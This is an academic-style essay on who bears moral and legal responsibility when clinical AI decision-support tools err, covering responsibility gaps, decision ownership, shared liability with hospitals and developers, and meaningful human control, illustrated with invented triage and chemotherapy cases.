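Using "ought implies can" to find gaps also raises a problem. If nobody can explain the tool's output, the principle implies that nobody has a duty to explain it, which is close to Tigard's reason for denying that there is a gap. Showing that a gap exists requires showing that the patient still has a claim on somebody. Lang and colleagues can do this for explanation. They cite Ryan Felder's argument that informed consent may include the right to ask how a team reached its recommendation, and a patient doesn't obviously lose that right because the software is hard to interpret.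 It is less clear that a patient could claim a warning about which particular prediction will fail, since no doctor could give a comparable warning about a drug.

Lang and colleagues reply to two groups who deny that there are responsibility gaps. One group appeals to accepted standards. A buyer may allow 2.5% of the goods in a factory's batches to be defective, so perhaps a tool that diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time is also within tolerance, and nobody has done wrong when it fails. Lang and colleagues object, as they do to the standard of care, that the tolerance itself may be too loose.

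Others, including the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, hold whoever delegated the task responsible for the harm. On this view, clinicians who use software to run a weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. Lang and colleagues reply that those clinicians had already decided how to allocate the resources and used the software only to carry out the draw, whereas the radiologist was using the software to decide what to do. They argue that since he and the system reached the diagnosis together, it would be strange for him to bear all the blame merely because the system cannot be blamed.

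*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* takes the opposing view that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. Lang and colleagues would agree that the tool cannot be responsible, but in their view this is how the gap arises.

Lang and colleagues reject the objection that the radiologist gave in too easily and should have asked a colleague, because he knew the system was more accurate than he was and could not find out why it disagreed with him. A second radiologist might have had the same blind spots. The first radiologist would still be to blame if he had, for example, looked at the wrong patient's X-ray.

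### Taking on responsibility without being to blame

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved should voluntarily take on the missing responsibility, which they call "responsibilization", a term they borrow from John Danaher. Hospitals and clinicians would fill the explanatory and retrospective gaps, and developers would fill the anticipatory and corrective ones.

They draw on Kiener's argument that people can make themselves responsible for something that nobody else is responsible for. Someone who says "it was my fault" may be admitting guilt or settling a dispute by accepting blame that nobody could prove. The radiologist would say that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, did not recommend a biopsy and is sorry for having failed his patient. The hospital might help with the family's losses even if it does not regard the error as malpractice. The developer would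 keep studying the system's errors to improve it.

Accepting undeserved blame normally goes beyond duty, so it isn't wrong to decline. Lang and colleagues think this case is different. They use Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person has no merely acceptable option. The generous act is especially praiseworthy, but failing to do it is wrong, even though the person can't be blamed for that failure.

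Lang and colleagues argue that it would be wrong for the radiologist to keep silent because everyone who builds, buys or uses a black box has chosen a kind of ignorance. They compare this choice to what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", which culpably leaves a person less able to know what they are doing. Refusing the technology would not avoid the problem, because human error and bias would remain. But those who choose it know that some patients will suffer from its mistakes, so they should accept the consequences.

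This reasoning is in tension with the claim that there is a gap. If clinicians are responsible for choosing to rely on a black box, they already have some responsibility for what follows and don't need to volunteer for it. If they did not choose to rely on it, as when a hospital puts a score on a nurse's screen, they have not accepted the consequences, and it is unclear why their silence would be wrong. By Kiener's own test, the radiologist also owes the family an explanation before he volunteers for anything, and the apology he volunteers is the kind people give when they are at fault.

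The remedy works best for redress. If a hospital pays for a family's losses and someone apologises sincerely, the family receives something they would otherwise have lacked. This does not make anyone blameworthy, so a father who wants to know whose fault it was will still have no answer. The remedy works less well for the other gaps. Taking responsibility for anticipating errors does not help a developer predict which patients they will affect, and taking responsibility for explaining an output does not help a doctor understand how the system produced it. Lang and colleagues argued that these gaps exist because nobody could perform the duties, and promising to perform them does not make anyone able to do so. In these cases the remedy determines who bears the consequences of failure. That can still be useful, because a developer who has to bear them has a reason to look for errors.

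A doctor may also fear that an apology will invite a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that if the tool makes diagnosis more accurate, there should be fewer errors to sue over. That may reassure the profession as a whole, but it doesn't address the risk to a doctor who has just apologised for an error.

There is also no guarantee that others will accept their share. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany about large language models. The trainees largely agreed that "the LLM said so" would not justify a clinical decision, and that using a model left their own responsibility unchanged, even if its support came as a relief. One would consider responsibility shared only if a manufacturer stated that an output was 99% likely to be correct and accepted legal responsibility for it. The interviews show what some trainees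 think and don't establish who is responsible, but this trainee had a reasonable worry about a voluntary scheme. A developer could decline to accept responsibility and, on Lang and colleagues' account, nobody could blame it.

### Whose value judgements the decision expresses

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that AI support can also threaten attributability, even when nobody has made an error. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses her own value judgements, as a cautious doctor's prescriptions express her caution. Attributability differs from blame, since a manager can take the blame for a decision that was really her employee's. According to Zeiser, a gap in attributability arises when a tool's built-in values strongly affect the outcome and its user has not endorsed them. He calls what is lost "decision ownership".

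In a hypothetical example, a tool advises on chemotherapy after surgery for breast cancer. Every patient who has chemotherapy faces a 20% risk of lasting nerve damage in the hands, but the benefit varies. The designers have set the tool to recommend chemotherapy whenever it would raise a patient's chance of being alive in ten years by more than 3 percentage points. At a gain of exactly 3 points, treating 100 patients would lead to three more survivors and 20 cases of nerve damage. The threshold therefore equates one extra survivor with about seven cases of nerve damage (20 ÷ 3).

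One patient would gain 4 points, so the tool recommends chemotherapy. She is a violinist and would accept the risk to her hands only for a gain of at least 5 points, which treats one extra survivor as worth four cases of nerve damage (20 ÷ 5). By her own weighing, she should refuse. But if the screen shows only "chemotherapy recommended", she and her oncologist may accept a trade-off that neither has seen. Checking the tool's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions are correct.

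The oncologist still controls the prescription, and one could blame her for not asking what mattered to her patient. But the decision does not reflect her judgement about when survival is worth the side effects. She would also struggle to answer for that part of the decision, because she could not say why 4 points was enough.

In some systems nobody has set a threshold. Zeiser discusses a neural network that uses other physicians' past decisions to predict which therapy clinicians would choose for a patient with metastatic breast cancer. It gives each therapy a probability, which a doctor can read as a recommendation score. A high score shows that physicians tended to choose the therapy for similar patients, but not why they thought the benefits were worth the side effects or whether they agreed about that.

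One remedy is to show users the values in a tool so that they can endorse or reject them. Zeiser does not think it is enough for the oncologist to happen to share the tool's values without knowing what they are. Software that explains an output after the fact could help her find out, though only in part. Zeiser cites a warning from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, do not show whether it was reasonable for those parts to matter. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to critics of such methods by arguing that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and help clinicians justify their decisions. If so, they narrow the explanatory gap that Lang and colleagues describe, although they would not show the violinist why 3 points was the right threshold.

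Another remedy is to let users set the values. The oncologist could ask the violinist how she weighs survival against nerve damage and enter a threshold of 5 points, which would change the recommendation. The values should be the patient's, since replacing the designers' preferences with the oncologist's would be no improvement. Zeiser focuses on the person making the decision, but he accepts that in medicine concern for that person and concern for the patient may coincide.

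A tool could also show only the predictions (a gain of 4 points and a 20% risk), without a recommendation. This would leave much more of the decision to the patient and doctor. Zeiser points out that even a description depends on value judgements, because somebody has to choose what to measure and which data to use. In the chemotherapy example, people chose to measure survival at ten years and decided how long nerve damage must continue to count as lasting.

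One objection is that doctors have always relied on other people's value judgements. A committee that writes a treatment guideline also has to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk. Zeiser concedes that nobody can avoid relying on studies and testimony that involve such judgements, but he thinks machine learning may be worse because its designers make many choices by intuition instead of a formal method. That is a difference of degree, and he accepts that attributability comes in degrees too. The difference also depends on what developers disclose. In the violinist's case, the developer could have shown the missing information, a single number, beside the recommendation, but the network that learned from past decisions has no such number.

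### The missed patient

The nurse in the invented emergency department accepted a low-risk rating for one of the ten critically ill patients the triage tool missed. If the patient showed no warning signs, nobody could have foreseen that the tool would miss this person, but anyone who had read its test results could have foreseen about ten such misses in every 1,000 arrivals. There may therefore be nobody to blame for this rating, but the hospital may still be to blame for running triage this way if it could have arranged something safer.

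The dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe is harder for her than for a doctor in intensive care, because she can seldom form a full opinion of her own in two minutes, which is a good reason not to blame her.

In this case, the explanatory gap is harder to close than the gap in redress. The clinician can tell the family what she saw and that the tool rated the patient as low risk, but not why it did. If the hospital and developer cannot explain the rating either, the family will never learn the reason, even if someone apologises and pays compensation.

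The tool's cut-off score also involves a value judgement. Suppose that a lower cut-off would catch five of the ten missed patients but cause 100 more false alarms, each making other patients wait longer. By keeping the present cut-off, the hospital treats finding one more critically ill patient as not worth 20 more false alarms (100 ÷ 5). The nurse might have weighed them differently, but nobody asked her. If the hospital kept the developer's default setting, it may not have considered the trade-off either. In that case, nobody in the department made the judgement that left the patient in the queue.

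### The comparison with drugs and laboratory tests

Medicine relied on treatments that nobody could explain long before it had AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Lang and colleagues report that the philosopher Alex London uses this point against those who worry about black-box AI. He adds that a doctor's overall impression of a patient is often just as opaque, and that doctors do not always record how they formed it. Similarly, most nurses could not explain the chemistry behind a laboratory's potassium result, but nobody thinks that a wrong result leaves a responsibility gap.

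Lang and colleagues answer that this may only reveal a double standard. The opacity of older practices may have been a problem too, and people had got used to it. That is possible, but anyone who argues this way must be ready to find responsibility gaps in ordinary prescribing, which would mean that AI did not create the gap.

Clinicians tend to know how their older tools fail, but software failures can be much harder to predict. If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, the potassium reading comes out too high, and staff who know this can repeat the test. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals had usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who saw only the low risk score might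 have sent such a patient home. Staff could find this pattern without interpreting the network by comparing the scores of patients with and without asthma, but only if they thought to check for an effect of asthma.

A laboratory test also leaves more of the interpretation to the clinician than an AI treatment recommendation does. A potassium result is one measurement, and the doctor decides what it means alongside everything else she knows. A recommended treatment already includes much of that interpretation, so an error in it is harder to separate from the rest of the evidence. This supports Habli and colleagues' point about control, though it applies less to AI that only supplies a figure.

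The comparison with drugs most weakens the case for an anticipatory gap. Lang and colleagues mention a contrast dye that caused extreme reactions in 1–3% of patients in one study. The clinical team should warn patients of the risk and have treatment ready, but nobody expects it to predict which patients will react. An emergency department can similarly prepare for its triage tool's mistakes by having someone recheck the pulse, breathing and blood pressure of patients it rated low-risk while they wait. If the department doesn't do this, the family of the missed patient has a complaint against the hospital, even if nobody can explain the rating.

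## The view that responsibility is shared with institutions and developers

People who hold this view think that when a triage tool misses a sick patient, the nurse using it shares responsibility with those who built the tool, bought it and set it up, because their choices determined much of the outcome before the patient arrived. For example, a hospital that never rechecks patients the tool rated low-risk has made a decision about the care of every one of them.

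### What others decided beforehand

Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, point out that buying, configuring and monitoring a system all affect the consultation. They call human oversight superficial when the person responsible for it lacks the training, time, information or authority to challenge the system's output.

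In the invented emergency department, a nurse with two minutes per patient accepted a low-risk rating for someone who was critically ill. Suppose that other people had already made these decisions:

| Decision | Effect on the missed patient | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The hospital chose a tool that misses one in five critically ill patients | The managers who signed the contract |
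| Alert threshold | A lower cut-off score might have flagged this patient, but would have caused more false alarms | The hospital, if its contract allows changes; otherwise the developer |
| Default setting | The screen opens with the tool's rating already selected, and the nurse must type a reason to change it | The developer's designers and the hospital's IT staff |
| Staffing | Nobody is free to recheck patients in the waiting room | Hospital managers, within their budget |
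| Time per patient | Two minutes leaves little room for an examination | The head of the department |
| Access to the model's limits | The nurse does not know which patients the tool tends to miss | The developer, which has the test results, and the hospital, which trains the staff |
| Penalties for overriding | A monthly report lists each nurse's unnecessary overrides | The managers who designed the report |

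If typing a reason takes 30 seconds, it uses a quarter of the nurse's time with the patient. She will tend to give one only when she is fairly sure the tool is wrong.

The monthly report could do more harm. If the nurses overrode 40 of the 865 low-risk ratings and four of those patients turned out to be critically ill, the report would list the other 36 overrides (90%) as unnecessary. Yet the nurses would have raised only nine false alarms for each critically ill patient they found (36 ÷ 4), compared with 20 if the cut-off were lowered. A manager who told them to override less often would discourage the better safeguard.

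Suppose that six of the ten missed patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart and can hide the racing pulse of a serious illness. A nurse who knew this could spend longer on patients who take these drugs. An overall error rate would not have shown the pattern. The developer could find it in its test data, but the nurse is unlikely to find it by seeing one patient at a time.

A tool can also get worse after the hospital buys it. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, one healthcare provider described a hospital that installs a model, forgets about it and fails to notice when it breaks six months later. The provider thought the hospital would then be accountable too.

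If staff started recording blood pressure in a new way and the triage tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the tool would miss 20 critically ill patients per 1,000 arrivals instead of 10. Among patients it rates low-risk, the proportion who are critically ill would rise from about 1.2% to 2.3% (20 of 875). A nurse who sees 100 of these patients in a shift would, on average, miss one more critically ill person, and she may never learn what happened to them. The hospital has records of all its patients, so it could detect the change if someone were looking for it.

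Having the power to change a decision doesn't make someone blameworthy for it. A department head who asked for a second nurse but could not get the money has a good explanation for the staffing level. But she or her managers still have to account for it, since the nurse on duty had no say.

### Smith, Birchley and Ives on developers

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, by the bioethicists Helen Smith, Giles Birchley and Jonathan Ives, focuses on the companies that develop the software. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which read a patient's record and ranked the possible treatments. Such a system is useful only if it can do something clinicians cannot, yet an IBM consultant said Watson did not decide what a doctor should do. Smith, Birchley and Ives think it is unjust for the doctor to bear all the responsibility for a decision that IBM designed the system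 to influence.

Smith and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, such as a doctor's duty to look after her patient, from backward-looking responsibility, which is accountability for harm that results from falling short of a standard. They argue that developers intend to affect patients' care, so developers should accept a duty of care like the clinician's. This duty means thinking through how their system could cause harm in a real clinic and reducing the risks they find. If they leave a risk alone because it is very small, they should be able to explain why.

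Smith and colleagues use two conditions for backward-looking responsibility, taken from the ethicist Giuliana Fuscaldo: the person acted voluntarily, and a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. Companies choose to sell clinical software, but a clinician may have less freedom to refuse it. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, says doctors may use a system. The hospital then buys it, the doctor's insurer expects her to use it and the patient asks for it.

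Matthias argued that nobody could fairly be responsible for a learning machine because nobody could predict what it would do. Smith and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. They call the outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable" because a developer can predict that some will be wrong, though not which ones, and that some clinicians will accept the wrong ones without noticing.

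Smith and colleagues illustrate joint responsibility with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. No hospital used the model on patients, but suppose a doctor had sent an asthmatic patient home because of its rating. The doctor should have known that the patient needed more care, and the developer should have dealt with the error before release. Smith and colleagues think both could plausibly be responsible.

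Smith and colleagues accept that a developer may discharge some of its responsibility by warning clinicians to check every output, and that a clinician is responsible if she follows glaringly dangerous advice. But developers know that people check imperfectly. They have also told the clinician that the system can find things she would miss, so when its output conflicts with her judgment and it cannot explain why, she is in the same position as the radiologist who recommended no biopsy. Smith and colleagues admit that their argument loses some of its force if a system can adequately explain its output.

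The argument gives stronger support for the claim that developers have a duty than for the claim that they are to blame when harm occurs. The maker of a blood-thinning drug can foresee that some patients will bleed and that some doctors will prescribe too much. Most people would blame the maker only if it hid the risk or could reasonably have reduced it. Smith and colleagues allow for this when they say that a developer who acts on foreseeable risks may avoid liability for the harm that still occurs.

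In the case of the missed patient, the developer's own tests showed roughly how many critically ill people the tool would miss. The developer may also have been able to foresee that a nurse would have only two minutes to catch them, depending on what the hospital had told it. If the developer knew about the two-minute limit and still told users to double-check every rating, it was relying on a check it had reason to think nobody could make.

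Smith and colleagues would hold the company responsible as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to work out what each engineer contributed to a harmful recommendation. The parties would agree on criteria for dividing responsibility before anyone used the system, and their shares would vary between incidents.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

If nobody arranges to share responsibility, it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Such a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. According to Smith and colleagues, clinicians protect software developers in this way.

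*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by Tom Lawton and colleagues, makes a similar point about the law. A liability sink is a clinician who absorbs the liability for a system's recommendations, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Suppose software advises a doctor to start a patient with diabetes on insulin. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Yet guidance from the NHS in England says a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

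Lawton and colleagues see a similar problem with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. They think the driver would probably still be liable in the UK. Clinicians are usually in a better position, because even a nurse with two minutes can look at the patient.

Patients' lawyers also have reasons to pursue the clinician. Lawton and colleagues expect a claim against her to be easier to prove than one against the developer, and her employer can usually pay it. They describe this as a risk and report no case in which a court has treated a user of clinical AI this way.

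Even if her employer pays the damages, a clinician may develop depression or post-traumatic stress after a serious error, and some clinicians have killed themselves. Learning from what went wrong can help clinicians cope. Lawton and colleagues fear that if nobody can understand an AI system's error, the only lesson will be to stop trusting or using the system.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI Liability Gap* calls it inequitable for responsibility for a defective AI product to fall squarely on the clinician. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* quotes Medical Protection's warning that a clinician could face a claim for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice. Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. Even so, clinicians who can't tell good advice from bad do face both risks.

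It might help if the software showed predictions without a recommendation, as Lawton and colleagues suggest. This would also have helped the violinist. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions made with real understanding. Smith and colleagues are less hopeful, because a clinician who cannot check a probability may rely on it much as she would rely on a recommendation. They are probably right about triage. A nurse who saw "1.2% risk of critical illness" instead of "low risk" would know a little more, but she still would not have time to examine patients.

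### Diffusion and the digital tumour board

Responsibility can also spread among so many people that it is hard to say who has it, which Bleher and Braun call diffusion. They illustrate it with a "digital tumour board", the neural network that learns from physicians' past decisions about breast cancer. At an ordinary tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to work out the best treatment for a patient. The digital version scores the options and lists similar past cases.

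Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes an operation dangerous. Her physician follows the recommendation, and she suffers serious harm. Causal responsibility is diffuse because the error could have entered when someone collected the data, trained the network or used the program, and even the designers may be unable to trace it.

Moral responsibility is diffuse for a different reason. The physician may have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. Or everyone may have done their job properly, but with historical records biased against patients of a certain age or weight. Bleher and Braun ask whether it would be fair to hold only the physician accountable when the developers, the software company and the hospital all had some part in the outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

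Legal responsibility can be spread across several parties even without AI. In German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for the department, and the management is responsible for staff and equipment. A patient can also sue the treating physician personally. Depending on their contracts, one or all of them may be responsible for a bad outcome.

Bleher and Braun think that diffusion of responsibility leads to a responsibility gap only when people manage it badly. The danger resembles the bystander effect, in which nobody at an emergency feels responsible enough to help. They propose giving people ways to monitor and control the system, and involving patients and clinicians in its design. Hospitals would also need a procedure for dealing with errors, including a place where patients can complain and have the harm acknowledged.

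Something like the bystander effect may explain why the patient was missed. The nurse expected the physician to recheck any doubtful case, while the physician assumed that the nurse had examined the patient properly. The hospital relied on both of them, and the developer relied on the hospital to monitor the tool. Each was applying the principle of confidence, but nobody in this department had the job of checking, which the principle requires if it is to protect patients.

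Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, warn of "passing the buck" and recommend defining each party's responsibilities in advance. Bleher and Braun's account is more useful for listing who might be responsible than for choosing between them. It doesn't settle what each party's responsibilities should be, which they expect to differ from one system to another.

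### Who accepts a share

Sharing responsibility also requires people to accept their part, and those furthest from the patient can most easily decline. In *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*, Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) introduce their study of how researchers in a decision-support consortium, whose work may lead to medical AI, saw their responsibility for what happened once their results reached the clinic. The researchers pointed to tensions within science and to the fact that other people use their results, in other places and at later times. Willem and colleagues call the outcome "suspended responsibility".

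The researchers had a point, because someone who publishes a method cannot know that a hospital will use it years later with a particular cut-off and two minutes per patient. This is a reason to give researchers a narrow responsibility, such as reporting where their model fails, and to expect more from the company that turns it into a product. But the company may also place responsibility on others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 27 people who work on AI, not specifically in medicine, from data labellers to the builders of finished systems. Each worked on only part of a supply chain, which made it easy for them to disown both flaws in the components they received and harm caused by later users.

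Doctors seem more willing to accept responsibility, though not always happily. For the Belgian study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 16 patients. The patients wanted an identifiable physician to be responsible. The physicians consistently said that responsibility ultimately stayed with them, even though they did not control how AI systems were designed or worked. One radiologist thought it would be better if developers took responsibility, and said software was "not worth the money" if doctors still had to supervise everything. Another described pressure to adopt AI so as not to "miss the boat", although it did not shorten the time spent looking at scans.

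Physicians' acceptance of this arrangement does not make it fair. The questions may also have influenced the answers. The interview guide included a question for patients about who should be responsible for an error, then a follow-up that offered the doctor, the developer or both as answers, but not the hospital. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may partly explain the focus on physicians.

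In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a study of software for heart disease, most respondents thought healthcare professionals should be fully responsible, but some cardiologists hesitated because the algorithms were opaque and could be wrong. The suggestion to share responsibility came mostly from patients. The study also notes that few writers have explained how clinicians and developers should divide it.

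### Whether sharing reduces the clinician's part

How responsibility is divided depends on the kind of responsibility. Financial liability is the simplest to divide. If a family receives £100,000 in compensation, the hospital might pay £70,000 and the developer £30,000, and the more one pays, the less the other has to. But the hospital's duty to explain its staffing to the family doesn't reduce the nurse's duty to tell them what she saw at the triage desk.

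It is less obvious whether more blame for one party means less for another. Smith and colleagues write that the developer's responsibility does not relieve the clinician of hers. But they also write that each party's proportion will vary, which seems to imply that the parties divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

If two surgeons each forget to check for a swab, neither seems less to blame because the other forgot too. Likewise, a hospital's carelessness in buying an AI tool does not make a nurse less to blame for ignoring a patient's obvious breathlessness. If she has only two minutes with a patient who looks well, she is excused because she has little chance of noticing the illness. She would have the same excuse if an epidemic had left the department short of staff through nobody's fault. The hospital's decisions can therefore reduce her blame by limiting what she can do or know, but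 its own blame does not cancel any of hers.

Sharing responsibility can also leave a family with nobody to ask. Some participants in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that patients would not know who was responsible for their care. The nurse might refer the family to the hospital, the hospital might refer them to the developer, and the developer might cite its instruction that a nurse should check every rating. The developer could volunteer to take responsibility, as Lang and colleagues propose, but it could also refuse.

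Di Palma and colleagues try to prevent this by giving clinicians and organisations separate duties. Clinicians would check important outputs and record their reasoning, while organisations would choose the systems, monitor them and train the staff. In the emergency department case, the hospital would have to answer the family's questions about the cut-off and the lack of rechecks, and obtain from the developer any explanations it could not give on its own. This only works if the hospital assigns someone to find the answers. Junior staff may also need protection when they report a fault, since they have less power than the managers who bought the tool.

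### The reply that hospitals have always shaped care

Defenders of full clinician responsibility can reply that hospitals were deciding which scanners to buy, which drugs to stock and how many nurses to employ long before AI, and doctors remained responsible for what they did with the resources they had. Even the arrangement Bleher and Braun describe in German hospitals existed before the software.

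The reply is right about the history, but that history also supports sharing responsibility, which has long extended beyond the clinician. If a hospital knowingly kept a faulty scanner in use in 1995, its managers were responsible for that decision, whatever the doctor who read the scans had done.

AI can still give decisions made above the clinician more influence over each patient. A hospital that stocks a drug leaves the doctor to decide who needs it, but a hospital that sets a triage cut-off has already begun to sort the patients. A badly chosen cut-off affects every shift, however good the nurse is, whereas a nurse's poor judgement endangers only the patients she sees. A regulator can remove a nurse from the professional register, but, as Smith and colleagues point out, software developers have no comparable professional regulation.

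## The view that responsibility depends on meaningful control

On the fourth view, responsibility for a decision depends on how much control people keep when they use AI support, so using it does not settle who is responsible. For example, two nurses at a hospital might use the same triage tool. One knows which patients the tool tends to miss and can move someone up the queue with a single tap. The other sees only a rating and has to justify every change to her manager. If both let a wrong rating stand, the first nurse might be to blame when the second would not be.

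Who officially makes a decision is a poor guide to who has meaningful control over it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) distinguishes software that supports a decision from software with "effective decision influence". An officially advisory recommendation may still determine who gets an operation if surgeons routinely defer to it or the hospital makes it hard for them to depart from it.

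Writers who hold this view call for meaningful human control, meaning enough control to keep humans responsible for what a system of people and machines does. The phrase comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the deaths these weapons caused. It was unclear what made control "meaningful", since a soldier who approves a target every few seconds takes part in each strike but may know almost nothing about whom he is killing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*.

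### Guidance control

Their account builds on a theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It aims to explain how Jones, in Frankfurt's thought experiment, can be responsible when he could not have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza distinguished the power to choose between alternatives, which Jones lacks, from guidance control, which depends on how the action actually comes about. Jones has guidance control because he acts for his own reasons.

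Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action responds to reasons. It need not respond to every good reason, but the person must recognise reasons in a way others can understand and be able to act on at least some of them. The movement of a surgeon's hand during a seizure does not meet this requirement, because the hand would have moved however strong the reason for keeping still. A surgeon who removes tissue because it looks diseased does meet it, since she would have left the tissue alone if it had looked healthy.

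The process must also be the person's own, which for Fischer and Ravizza means that she has come to see herself as someone others can fairly praise or blame for what she does. They also allow responsibility to rest on control the person had earlier. A surgeon who operates after a month of seizures cannot control his hand when the next one comes, but he had control when he decided to operate.

### Tracking and tracing

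Fischer and Ravizza's theory describes a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a system of people, software and rules, and they state its conditions as requirements that designers can build for.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) write in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that if the relevant people's intentions, values or principles were different, the system's behaviour should be different too. Suppose a department wants to see anyone with chest pain and a family history of heart disease within ten minutes. If the record has no field for family history, the software will leave such a patient where he is in the queue, whatever he tells the nurse. The department as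 a whole still tracks the reason if the nurse can move him up.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person, and ideally more, must understand what the technology can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. A developer who knows the error rates but regards every error as the user's problem does not meet this condition. Neither does a conscientious nurse who wrongly believes the tool rarely misses anyone.

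Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. A pharmacy system that blocks tenfold overdoses may serve a doctor's reasons better than the doctor would when tired, if somebody understands when the block can fail and accepts responsibility for it. A person who clicks "accept" a hundred times in a shift may add no meaningful control. The argument from supervision relies heavily on the formal power to overrule a system, but on this view that power counts only if people can use it for good reasons.

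### The missed patient under two designs

In the invented emergency department, six of the ten critically ill patients the triage tool misses take beta blockers, which can hide a racing pulse. Suppose 60 of the 865 patients it rates as low risk take these drugs. Then one in ten of those 60 is critically ill, compared with about one in 200 of the others (4 of 805). The hospital could use this information or leave it in the developer's test report.

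| | Bare score | Score with support |
|---|---|---|
| What the nurse sees | "Low risk" | "Low risk", with a warning that the tool often misses patients on beta blockers |
| Time | Two minutes for everyone | Three extra minutes for each patient with a warning |
| Override | A typed reason and an entry in a monthly report | One tap, no penalty, and a physician who responds |
| Tracking | Signs of illness may not change the queue | Signs that the nurse finds can change the queue |
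| Tracing | Nobody both understands the tool and accepts responsibility for its use | The nurse knows its main weakness, and a named manager reviews its misses |

A man on beta blockers tells the nurse that he nearly fainted on the way in. Given only the score, she sees a normal pulse and a low-risk rating and does not know that neither is reassuring in his case. He keeps his place in the queue, although there is good reason to move him. Nobody has told her how often the tool is wrong, so she does not meet the tracing condition either. A manager who has read the test results may understand the tool better, but he does not meet the condition if he assumes that its mistakes are the nurses' responsibility.

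With the better design, the nurse has five minutes, a reason to distrust the pulse and a physician to call. If she skips the examination to save time, she is to blame, because she knew about the danger and could have acted on it. Even with this control, she would still miss any of the other four patients who showed no sign of illness, and she is not to blame for those errors because she had no way of noticing them.

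The hospital's managers are responsible for choosing the design, much as the surgeon was responsible for deciding to operate. It is less clear whether their responsibility is enough to make control meaningful. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, who might be a manager. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think that in medicine it isn't enough to trace responsibility to someone remote, such as a lawmaker, because only physicians can account for the duties that arise between clinician and patient. This stricter reading suits the family, who will want to hear from someone who saw him.

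### Whose reasons count

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to NarxCare, software that scores US patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors see the score and still decide whether to prescribe. The full list of inputs isn't public, but the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that they include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey may mean that a patient is "doctor shopping", or visiting several doctors to collect more drugs, but people in rural areas also travel far. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite a study in which 20% of the patients flagged for doctor shopping had cancer.

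In one case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb, because she had a high score, and nobody gave her a chance to explain. It later turned out that her record included medication for her pet.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone as a knower. A doctor does this if he discounts a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. It can also happen when people have no concept for an experience, as with postnatal depression before medicine recognised it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways such injustice can keep a patient's reasons out of a decision.

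Under the objectification constraint, clinicians treat the patient as a source of data and overlook what she could tell them, such as why she drove 80 miles to a pharmacy. Under the capacity constraint, a patient whom clinicians have repeatedly disbelieved loses confidence in her ability to describe her own illness. Under the self-silencing constraint, the patient could describe her illness but keeps quiet because she expects nobody to take her seriously. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering". An override button doesn't help in any of these situations, because the doctor never learns of a reason to use it.

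The evidence is strongest for objectification. In one study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the patients had an acute condition they could verify. Other research found that some clinicians who saw such a profile ended the conversation or did not mention the profile to the patient. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio infer that patients will lose confidence or silence themselves. That is plausible, but they do not report a study that measured it among people with NarxCare scores.

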